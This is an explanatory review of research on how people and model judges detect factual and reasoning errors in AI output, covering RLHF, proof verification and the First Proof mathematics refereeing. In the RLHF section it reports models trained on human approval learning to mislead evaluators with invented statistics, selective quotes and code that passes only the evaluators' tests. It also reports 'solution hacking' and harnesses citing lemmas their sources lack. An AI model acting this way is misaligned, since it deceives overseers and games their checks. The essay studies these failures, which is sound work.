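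Students' satisfaction with their own work was almost unrelated to how many errors they found (a correlation of 0.015). Students who habitually left judgements to AI did worse, by about 4 percentage points for each point on a five-point scale of this habit.

### Do experts notice more?

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) also argues that flawed reasoning is harder for students to detect than false facts or citations, but it surveyed their experiences and didn't test this. The computer engineering students it surveyed most often reported hallucinations in coding and technical topics. That fits the argument, but they may ask about these topics more often. The survey also cites a study in which medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting hallucinations overall and 44.2% on complex clinical material.

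Some evidence suggests that experts are far from reliable at catching errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Noticing a problem didn't necessarily lead them to change their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

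These percentages aren't comparable with the crowd workers' results, because a wrong rating is a different kind of error from a missing step in an argument. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a benchmark, found that almost all the models it tested outperformed individual human experts at judging flawed medical solutions, but notes that a panel of clinicians might have done better.

Even experts can overlook an omission until someone points it out. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, expert raters initially disagreed on a model's explanation of a trauma report. An audit then found that the explanation had left out information critical to the patient's safety, and all the raters gave it the lowest score. This is only one case, but it shows how an audit can help readers compare a text with what it should have included.

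Conditions were more favourable in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. All ten experts commented on incorrect answers without being told what types of error to look for, but the answers were about their own papers, which few readers could have known better. The study doesn't establish what share of the errors they noticed, or whether a non-expert would have noticed fewer.

### When an explanation helps

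Written reasoning can make errors easier to detect by giving readers something to examine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants saw an AI system's answer either alone or with one of three kinds of support:

| Support | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
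|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Model-written explanations made people more likely to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. Recovery from wrong answers rose by 20 points, but it should have fallen if fluent reasoning only made answers more persuasive.

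This is good evidence against the general claim that explanations mislead non-experts. But even with the best support, participants failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers. LSAT questions also contain the information needed to solve them, so a participant can check an explanation against the question. Someone reading the pooled answer about kidney stones isn't given the information needed to check it.

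### Training on human approval

Whether an explanation helps readers may also depend on how developers trained the model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

Raters can score a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve all of those answers. Half of the wrong answers contain obvious errors, and raters approve 20% of them. The other half contain subtle errors, and raters approve 80%. Overall approval is 75%. If training replaces every obvious error with a subtle one, approval rises to 90%, although the model still answers only half of the questions correctly. Wrongful acceptance, the share of wrong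 answers that people judge to be right, rises from 50% to 80%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

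| Task and training signal | Wrongful acceptance before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, trained on simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The paper's abstract reports increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, wrongful acceptance rose by about 60% in both tasks.

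After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. With the first reading model, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem.

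Training the reading models with RLHF made both kinds of error harder to notice. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and their arguments were more consistent, with subtler causal fallacies. Evaluators easily noticed when a model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, but this happened less often after RLHF.

In programming, after RLHF, the model often wrote code that passed every test the evaluators tried but failed others. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for a program it wrote before RLHF. The evaluators noticed the earlier program's fault more easily because that program failed their first test and had a clearer structure.

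Wen and colleagues didn't measure wrongful acceptance separately for errors of fact and errors of method, so their experiment can't show whether RLHF hides one kind better than the other. In principle, training on approval favours whatever errors raters miss. If raters miss omissions most often, as Park and colleagues' readers did, training could favour omissions most, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

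The programming result is also only indirect evidence about human approval, because Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train on and instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. Passing these tests correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators. Both language models were small systems from 2023, and the study didn't compare evaluators of different ability. It demonstrates a way for training to make errors harder to detect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in current models.

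### When evaluators merge the criteria

Evaluators may not keep their scores for facts and reasoning separate, even when asked to. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Plausibility as Failure*, a small study at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 questions. They used five-point scales in the first two rounds and reported errors with yes-or-no answers and comments in the third.

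The evaluators often confused correctness with depth or consistency, and groundedness (whether sources support an answer) with depth. They also tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more references. In one case, three evaluators scored the relevance of the same travel advice and gave it the lowest score, a middle score and the highest score.

Some of the errors evaluators missed were answers that didn't fit the question. One user wanted to see Japan's cherry blossoms but could travel only in mid-May. Le Chat recommended three cherry-blossom festivals held outside that period, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms would usually be gone by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported this kind of irrelevant information. In another case, Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter didn't exist, but then listed changes related to it. None of the three evaluators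 objected to this speculation.

This evidence is suggestive at most. The evaluators, the two analysts who interpreted their judgements and the manager who ran the process all belonged to the same research team. The evaluators didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, but there was no comparison group, and the questions and forms changed between rounds. The team also had to drop the first round's citation scores because of a copying mistake. It is also unclear which chatbots were tested, because the text lists DeepSeek and Le Chat where a table lists Claude and Copilot.

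Oliveira and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations increased users' confidence even when they were less accurate. Wen and colleagues similarly say that people may approve a flawed answer because it is verbose, citing earlier work by Kabir and colleagues on ChatGPT's programming answers.

An organisation that uses separate scores could test them with planted errors. Changing a correct figure to a false one should lower the score for facts, and replacing a fair comparison with an unfair one should lower the score for reasoning. If both scores fall in each case, or neither falls, the scores aren't measuring the two kinds of error separately.

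## Scoring the steps instead of the final answer

Human judgement is slow as well as unreliable, so most tests of language models use questions with known answers. In *outcome scoring*, a program compares the last line of each response with the known answer and ignores everything before it. This is fast, but it can't detect an error of method that ends in a correct answer.

Suppose a league has six teams, and each pair of teams meets twice, once at each team's ground. A model has to work out the number of matches:

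> Each of the 6 teams has 5 opponents, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of teams. Each pair plays a match, so there are 30 matches.

The first sentence counts each of the 15 pairs twice, and the second leaves out the return matches. One mistake doubles the total and the other halves it, so the final answer is right and outcome scoring gives it full marks. If each pair met only once, the same reasoning would still give 30, but the right answer would be 15.

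Outcome scoring doesn't work for proofs at all. The question already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to compare.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced *IneqMath*, a set of 200 olympiad-level problems about inequalities. In a typical problem, the model has to find the largest constant C for which an inequality always holds. A model can often guess C by trying a few numbers, but this doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

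One model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compared each final answer with the correct one. Four others looked for specific faults in the steps: generalising from a few examples, skipping a necessary justification, rounding where the argument needs an exact value, and miscalculating. These are some of the results:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no fault in the steps |
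|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

The two scores rank the models differently. Of these four, o3 had the fewest right answers but the largest number of sound solutions. A limit on answer length may have held it back, because it did better when allowed longer answers. Skipped justifications were by far the most common fault. On average, 85% of a model's solutions contained one, while only 7% contained a miscalculation.

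Strict judges could explain part of the gap, but human graders found a similar one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which Mahdavi and colleagues manually graded solutions to 455 olympiad problems. When o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time. On IneqMath, the figure for o1 is 8.0/62.5, or 12.8%. The close match is partly luck, since the problems were different.

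These models are old by now. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested eleven models, most of them newer, on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for *solution hacking*, in which a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or checking a remembered candidate, without the derivation the problem was meant to test. A panel of three model judges decided which solutions qualified:

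| Model | Right answer | Right answer, not flagged | Share of right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

The gap is much smaller than on IneqMath, but the two studies measured different things. A solution that skips a justification could fail on IneqMath without being a hack. The panel also flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook exercises, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts.

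Not every hack is an error of method. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the number theory they expected with a search. But the search is sound, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. Other hacks, such as inferring a general formula from a few cases, are clearly unsound. The percentages in the table therefore include both unsound reasoning and sound reasoning that the examiners didn't want.

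Ren and colleagues call their hack rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had identified in a sample of solutions. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. With those error rates, it would overcount hacks if they made up less than about 30% of solutions, because false alarms would outnumber misses. The false-alarm rate must be lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, but the reported hack rate for any one model could still be too high or too low.

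In a second, more convincing experiment, Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them reply that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were right and not flagged also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. It should have risen if the models had used shortcuts only for convenience, because they would have replaced them with proper derivations.

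### Labelling each step

*Step scoring* grades the reasoning itself. Researchers can use it to grade a model's solutions, or to test whether a judge is good enough to do the grading. The second use works like this:

1. Researchers split a written solution into steps.
2. Experts label each step as right or wrong.
3. A judge, usually a language model, reads the solution without the labels and marks the steps it considers wrong.
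4. The researchers compare the judge's marks with the experts' labels.

A step label reflects whether a step follows from the previous ones, which claim-by-claim factuality scores do not. An expert would mark both sentences of the league answer as wrong.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the first large collection of such labels, for use in training. *FindTheFlaws* describes it as 800,000 human judgements of steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step produced more reliable mathematical reasoning than feedback on the final answer alone.

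ProcessBench, from 2024, tests whether judges can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there isn't one. Its problems range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Only about a tenth are open-ended, so a judge that knows the right answer can often tell that a solution contains an error without following the argument.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this harder in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. A step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or cites a result without stating and applying it properly, which means that many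 omissions also count as errors.

More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. A proof is correct only if every step is, so even a low error rate per step makes most long proofs wrong.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. One specialised model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in their study. The weaker judges failed because they accepted nearly every step. The two summary scores reported for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones.

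### Precision and recall

A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure, since a judge that accepts every step is 90% accurate if 90% of the steps are right. Researchers therefore usually report precision and recall, as Iwamoto and colleagues did for newspaper errors. For the steps of a proof, the formulas are:

- precision = real errors flagged / all steps flagged
- recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

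Suppose a proof has ten steps, and experts mark steps 4, 7, 8 and 9 as wrong. A judge flags steps 4, 6 and 7. Two of its three flags are real errors, so its precision is 67%. It found two of the four errors, so its recall is 50%. A judge that flagged all ten steps would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40%.

Researchers can also calculate both figures for whole proofs, counting a proof as flagged if the judge flags any step. This is more forgiving, because a judge that flagged only step 6 would correctly reject the proof for a bad reason, much as the league answer reached 30. *FindTheFlaws* notes that most research on supervising AI systems has checked only whether judges reach the right verdict.

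GPT-5 was the best judge overall in Pandit and colleagues' results. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong cases) was 90% for whole proofs and 87% for single steps, but 71% for finding the first wrong step.

### Checking a proof in blocks

A judge that reads a long proof in one go has to keep track of every definition and earlier result. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried to make the job easier by rewriting the proof first. They borrowed the idea from languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Translating research mathematics into Lean can take months or years, so their version stays in ordinary prose. It has four stages:

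1. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and lists the other modules it relies on. No module may rely on itself, directly or through others, which rules out circular reasoning between modules. The model can also compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises and the conclusions of the modules it relies on, and assumes that those conclusions are correct.
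3. The model combines the reports into a verdict. Its instructions say how strict to be, for example whether to ignore typos.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

One of their examples is a flawed solution to a 2024 IMO problem. An early part of the solution shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} has mixed signs but no such pair. In the original text, the two statements are far apart and sound alike. The rewritten proof lists the earlier result among the lemma's premises, exactly as the solution proved it, and the judge detected the difference.

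The rewriting is also the method's main risk. A model that improves a proof while translating it could fill a gap in the original, and the judge would then approve an argument that the original proof didn't make. The comparison in the first stage is meant to prevent this, and leaving it out made the results on Hard2Verify worse.

Barkallah and colleagues compared their block method with a judge that reads the original proof. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs, but the block method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. For whole proofs, the block method had higher recall but no consistent advantage in precision.

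The second test used 100 mathematics papers from arXiv with 109 known errors. Barkallah and colleagues found these errors by searching for revised papers whose authors had admitted to a mistake in a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. The block method found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. Some of the false alarms could be real errors that nobody has reported.

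The third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results from the First Proof project, in which mathematicians had refereed the proofs and identified 24 errors. This time the judge was GPT-5.5, and it had to explain what was wrong as well as where:

| Method, one run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original proof | 76% | 54% |
| Checking blocks | 77% | 66% |

There were 24 errors in total, so this difference amounts to about three errors. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees had agreed, and left out one AI system whose proofs contained many errors each, so the cases are probably clearer than those a journal would receive. Still, the method did better in all three tests, and on a sample of the arXiv papers it helped both small and large versions of GPT-5.4. This is reasonable evidence that breaking up a proof helps.

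### Why repeated runs raise recall and lower precision

In the ten-step example, the judge flagged steps 4, 6 and 7. Suppose it reads the proof again and flags steps 2, 4 and 8. If a flag from either run counts, the flagged steps are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Recall rises from 50% to 75%, because the second run found the error in step 8. Precision falls from 67% to 60%, because the second run also flagged step 2, which has no error.

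Recall can't fall in this procedure, since another run can add flags but never remove one. Precision usually falls because the judge runs out of real errors to find, while there are still plenty of correct steps to flag by mistake. If each run flags a given error with probability r, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs flags it is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. The same formula applies to false alarms. Here are the average results for a proof with two wrong steps and eight correct ones, if each run flags a wrong step 60% of the time and a correct step 5% of the time:

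| Runs | Wrong steps flagged (of 2) | Correct steps flagged (of 8) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.78 | 68% | 84% |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.48 | 57% | 97% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 43% | Almost 100% |

Repeated runs aren't independent, because a model tends to miss the same errors each time. On the First Proof proofs, extra runs hardly improved recall for the judge that read the original text, and raised the block method's recall only from 66% to 71%.

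*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) compared rejecting a proof after a single objection with taking a majority vote. Majority voting barely helped. If each verification run has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of five independent runs will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 16% of the time.

Their best method first checks the whole proof, then halves, then smaller pieces, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it raised the share of flawed olympiad proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

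Some of those rejections were right. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 proofs that human graders had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed, in another nine it had found something minor, and in only two was its objection nonsense. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave nonsensical objections in 18 cases out of 20. Expert labels can therefore make a strong judge's precision look worse than it is.

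Whether to use more runs depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A mathematician about to publish might happily look through five false alarms to find one real error, but someone screening thousands of chatbot answers probably couldn't check that many.

### How reliable model judges are

Model judges have improved a lot since GPT-4.1, but they still miss many errors that experts find. In Ren and colleagues' study, a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts on 75% of solutions. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the disagreement may come from the experts. A model that is good at mathematics can also be poor at grading it. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, was only 50% accurate at grading IMO proofs.

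Judges also have trouble deciding how much an error matters. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares model and human grades for university-level proofs, a model judge may notice a fatal error and still give generous partial credit, as if a proof were a "bag of valid mathematical statements". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that never stated a connectivity assumption it needed. The model praised the proof's structure and didn't mention the omission.

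Solutions written by people seem to be particularly difficult for models to grade. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no model matched an expert's exact grade on more than 38% of students' solutions. A second human grader using the same marking scheme came considerably closer to the expert's grades.

Style may be part of the reason. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models grade solutions to research-level problems. Each problem had one correct solution by the mathematician who set it, plus four correct and five wrong solutions by language models. GPT-OSS-120B scored the mathematician's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of the problems. The mathematicians' solutions were often terse, and Son and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for long, conventionally formatted answers. Earlier studies had also found this preference in model judges.

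Son and colleagues then examined 112 wrong solutions that this judge had scored above average but their own method had scored below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need in order to check the solution, and 31% justified an important claim by appealing to a "known result" without stating the theorem or its conditions. These cases aren't typical of wrong solutions, since they chose ones on which the two methods disagreed. But human readers also tend to accept fluent solutions with omissions like these.

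The evidence on confident tone is weaker. The closest thing to it that has been studied is appealing to known results, and Son and colleagues cite other work suggesting that these appeals influence model judges. Measuring the effect of tone properly would require giving a judge hedged and confident versions of the same flawed proof, as Park and colleagues did with human readers. Son and colleagues didn't do this, and they didn't vary length separately from content.

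Model judges seem to do better when asked more specific questions. On IneqMath, a single judge that assessed everything at once agreed poorly with human graders. Of the four judges that each looked for one type of fault, three were at least 91% accurate on a set of 80 solutions, while the one that checked calculations was 71% accurate. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a model judge detected far more omissions once it had a description of the possible errors. But somebody has to know in advance which errors to look for.

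### Testing a solution on related problems

Son and colleagues' own method doesn't ask a judge to read the solution critically at all. It tests whether the solution is useful:

1. Take a hard problem and a proposed solution to it.
2. Find a related problem with a known answer that the same idea should solve.
3. Give a model the original problem and the proposed solution, and ask it to solve the related problem.
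4. Repeat this many times. The proposed solution's score is the share of attempts that give the right answer.

The league answer shows why this might work. Its two mistakes cancel in the original problem, but a model that applied the same reasoning to a league where each pair meets only once would answer 30 instead of 15.

Son and colleagues used 70 research-level problems, each with up to two related problems, all written by mathematicians. With GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-scoring solution was correct 76% of the time, versus 67% when the same model acted as an ordinary judge. The chance that a correct solution outscored a wrong one rose from 71% to 80%. The method was also much fairer to the mathematicians' own solutions, scoring them above the average wrong solution for 83% of the problems. Both methods used 64 attempts per solution, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation.

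The related problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. A capable model would count the league matches correctly whatever example it had seen, so we would learn nothing about the example from its answer. On a set of easier competition problems, the ordinary judge's first choice was correct 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the new method. Related problems are also expensive, as the mathematicians received about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. Son and colleagues had some success with model-generated problems.

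The score is most useful for choosing among several attempts at a problem that is hard to check. It doesn't show where a solution goes wrong.

### Reading a model's internal activations

All these methods evaluate the text, but researchers can also examine what happens inside a model as it reads that text. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called *activations*. Researchers can record the activations for right and wrong answers and train a small program, called a *detector*, to tell the two sets apart.

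Such detectors often learn something superficial, like the wording of one test, and fail on other tests. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tries to avoid this by combining three signals: how the activations change from one layer to the next, which of 128 broad regions they fall into by the end of the answer, and their direction, regardless of their size. The detector scores several possible answers to each question and picks the highest-scoring one.

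The researchers trained detectors on single multiple-choice tests of reasoning and then tried them on others. They also tried them on four tests of facts, without further training. In three of these, the wrong options differ from the true text by one altered fact. The fourth asks whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. This table shows how often a detector for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, picked the right option, averaged over three training tests. The last column shows what happens if we simply pick the option that the model itself considers most probable:

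| Test | Detector | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning tests, average | 75% | 55% |
| Altered facts, Wikipedia | 52% | 58% |
| Altered facts, news | 58% | 72% |
| Altered facts, expert topics | 70% | 75% |
| Claims checked against evidence | 67% | 65% |

The detector did better on all four factual tests than two simpler detectors with the same training. The researchers conclude that it responds to correctness in general rather than to one kind of reasoning. If so, errors of fact and errors of method would share something inside the model, even though readers need different skills to find them.

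The experiment doesn't establish this, because its "reasoning errors" are just wrong multiple-choice options. One of the training tests, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions, where wrong choices often come from getting a fact wrong, so the detector was probably trained on some errors of fact. None of the options was an argument with true premises and an unsupported conclusion, like the pooled answer about kidney stones.

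The last column of the table suggests that the two kinds of error differ. The model's own probabilities beat the detector on the three tests with altered facts but did far worse on the reasoning tests. A single wrong fact tends to make a sentence improbable, while a badly reasoned answer can still be probable text. The paper also cites earlier work in which the internal signals of correctness for different tasks had almost nothing in common.

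A better test would use pairs of answers in which every statement is true but only one answer's conclusion follows. Picking the sound answer with a detector trained only on false statements would be much stronger evidence of a shared signal. For now, these detectors have little practical use for someone checking a chatbot. This one can compare answers but can't assess a single answer. It also needs separate training for each model and access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally provide.

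## Expert grading and machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Two statisticians can both have good reasons for disagreeing about whether a method suits the data, but mathematicians rarely disagree about a method for long, because one counterexample settles the question. Suppose someone tries to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n by calculating it for n from 0 to 39 and getting a prime each time. All 40 values are correct, but the inference is unsound, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

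Mathematicians can also settle a dispute over a proof by writing out every step in enough detail for a computer to check. This makes mathematics the clearest place to test whether a fluent argument is valid. Referees still need some judgement because published proofs leave out routine steps, and someone has to decide which steps are routine.

### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own work. They have solved each problem but not yet published the solution, so a model can't find it online. In February 2026 they released the first ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and then published their own proofs, but they didn't grade the answers.

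The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also tried the problems with a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

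In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight of the problems, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The article describes two typical faults. A model may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A reader has to study the cited paper to find the first fault and redo the calculation to find the second. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, so they set up formal refereeing for the next batch.

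### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how they ran the second test:

1. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages.
2. The organisers ran four AI systems on them, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times to draft and check a solution.
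3. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees.
4. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict.

One harness was missing a solution because of a technical fault, which left 39 to grade. The first two ratings counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions determined whether a solution passed. The organisers told referees to class revisions as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the gap without a second review. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its citations. A pass therefore means that the argument was sound or easy to repair, but the text could still contain errors.

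Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best attempt on each of two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. All ten were problems that several models had already failed to solve in 30-minute trials, so the systems might do better on a more ordinary selection.

The referees repeatedly reported the same fault. The solutions tended to handle the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest steps, sometimes by attributing a key claim to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain it. This can mislead readers who judge a proof by how thorough it looks, because the proof fails in one thin paragraph among pages of correct detail.

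The UCLA harness did this on a probability question. In the question, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is switched on independently with probability p, so the weights that are on add up to p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which their sum is at least p with probability at least p. The harness based its answer on two lemmas that it presented as consequences of published work. Neither lemma seems to appear in the cited papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas. All three referees recommended rejection. Misdescribing the sources was an error of fact, but it also hid an omission, because the harness cited them where it should have given an argument.

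Another solution used a theorem where its conditions fail. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper can form a smooth Möbius band (a loop with a half-twist) only if it is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed the problem of proving the same limit for a strip made of triangles that stretch along some edges and shrink along others. Momus, the Princeton harness, applied the original theorem, which doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that distances along the strip stay the same, as they do in paper. Momus did label its solution partial, and its developers reported technical faults in some of its runs.

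The reverse also happened. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly by a team at ETH Zürich, produced a solution to a problem in computability theory that one referee considered essentially flawless. The same referee called its summary of the strategy misleading at best and perhaps simply false. The proof did not depend on the summary, but a non-expert who read only the summary would have been misled about how the proof worked.

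Citations were a problem throughout, even though the harnesses tried to check them. Referees flagged 12 of the 39 solutions for citations that were wrong, didn't support the claim or didn't exist. They flagged 15, including four of those 12, for failing to cite relevant work. Three systems solved the Möbius problem by adapting Schwartz's own paper, in places line by line and with his labels for points, and two of them didn't cite it. Uncredited borrowing doesn't make a proof wrong, so it is neither an error of fact nor an error of method. Looking up the listed references can't reveal it.

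Grading of this quality takes a lot of expert time. The referees met for two days, so if all 30 worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at all ten problems cost $117. But researchers can reuse the referees' reports to test model judges, as Barkallah and colleagues did with their block method.

### When a wrong proof scores below a blank

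First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for its third batch, published on 14 October 2026, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, that a withheld solution scored 0, and that 0.5 or more counted as correct.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the same kind of penalty for short factual questions, and First Proof applied it to whole arguments. In a simplified version where a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

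Five systems took part, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind them:

| System | Main models | Correct solutions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic provided, was the system that left problems blank. It withheld five solutions, and three of the five it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right. Under the simplified scoring, Astra would earn 7 − 3 = 4 points and Siege 3 − 2 = 1. The referees had five fewer solutions to grade because Siege withheld those it apparently had low confidence in, but the ones it submitted were no more reliable than Astra's. With so few problems, and different models behind the two systems, this is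 weak evidence about whether the penalty makes models more careful.

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more than in June, although the problems were different and the underlying models were newer. A harness can also lower a model's score. Astra solved seven problems on its own, at a total cost of $36, while MerLean, which used Astra, solved four.

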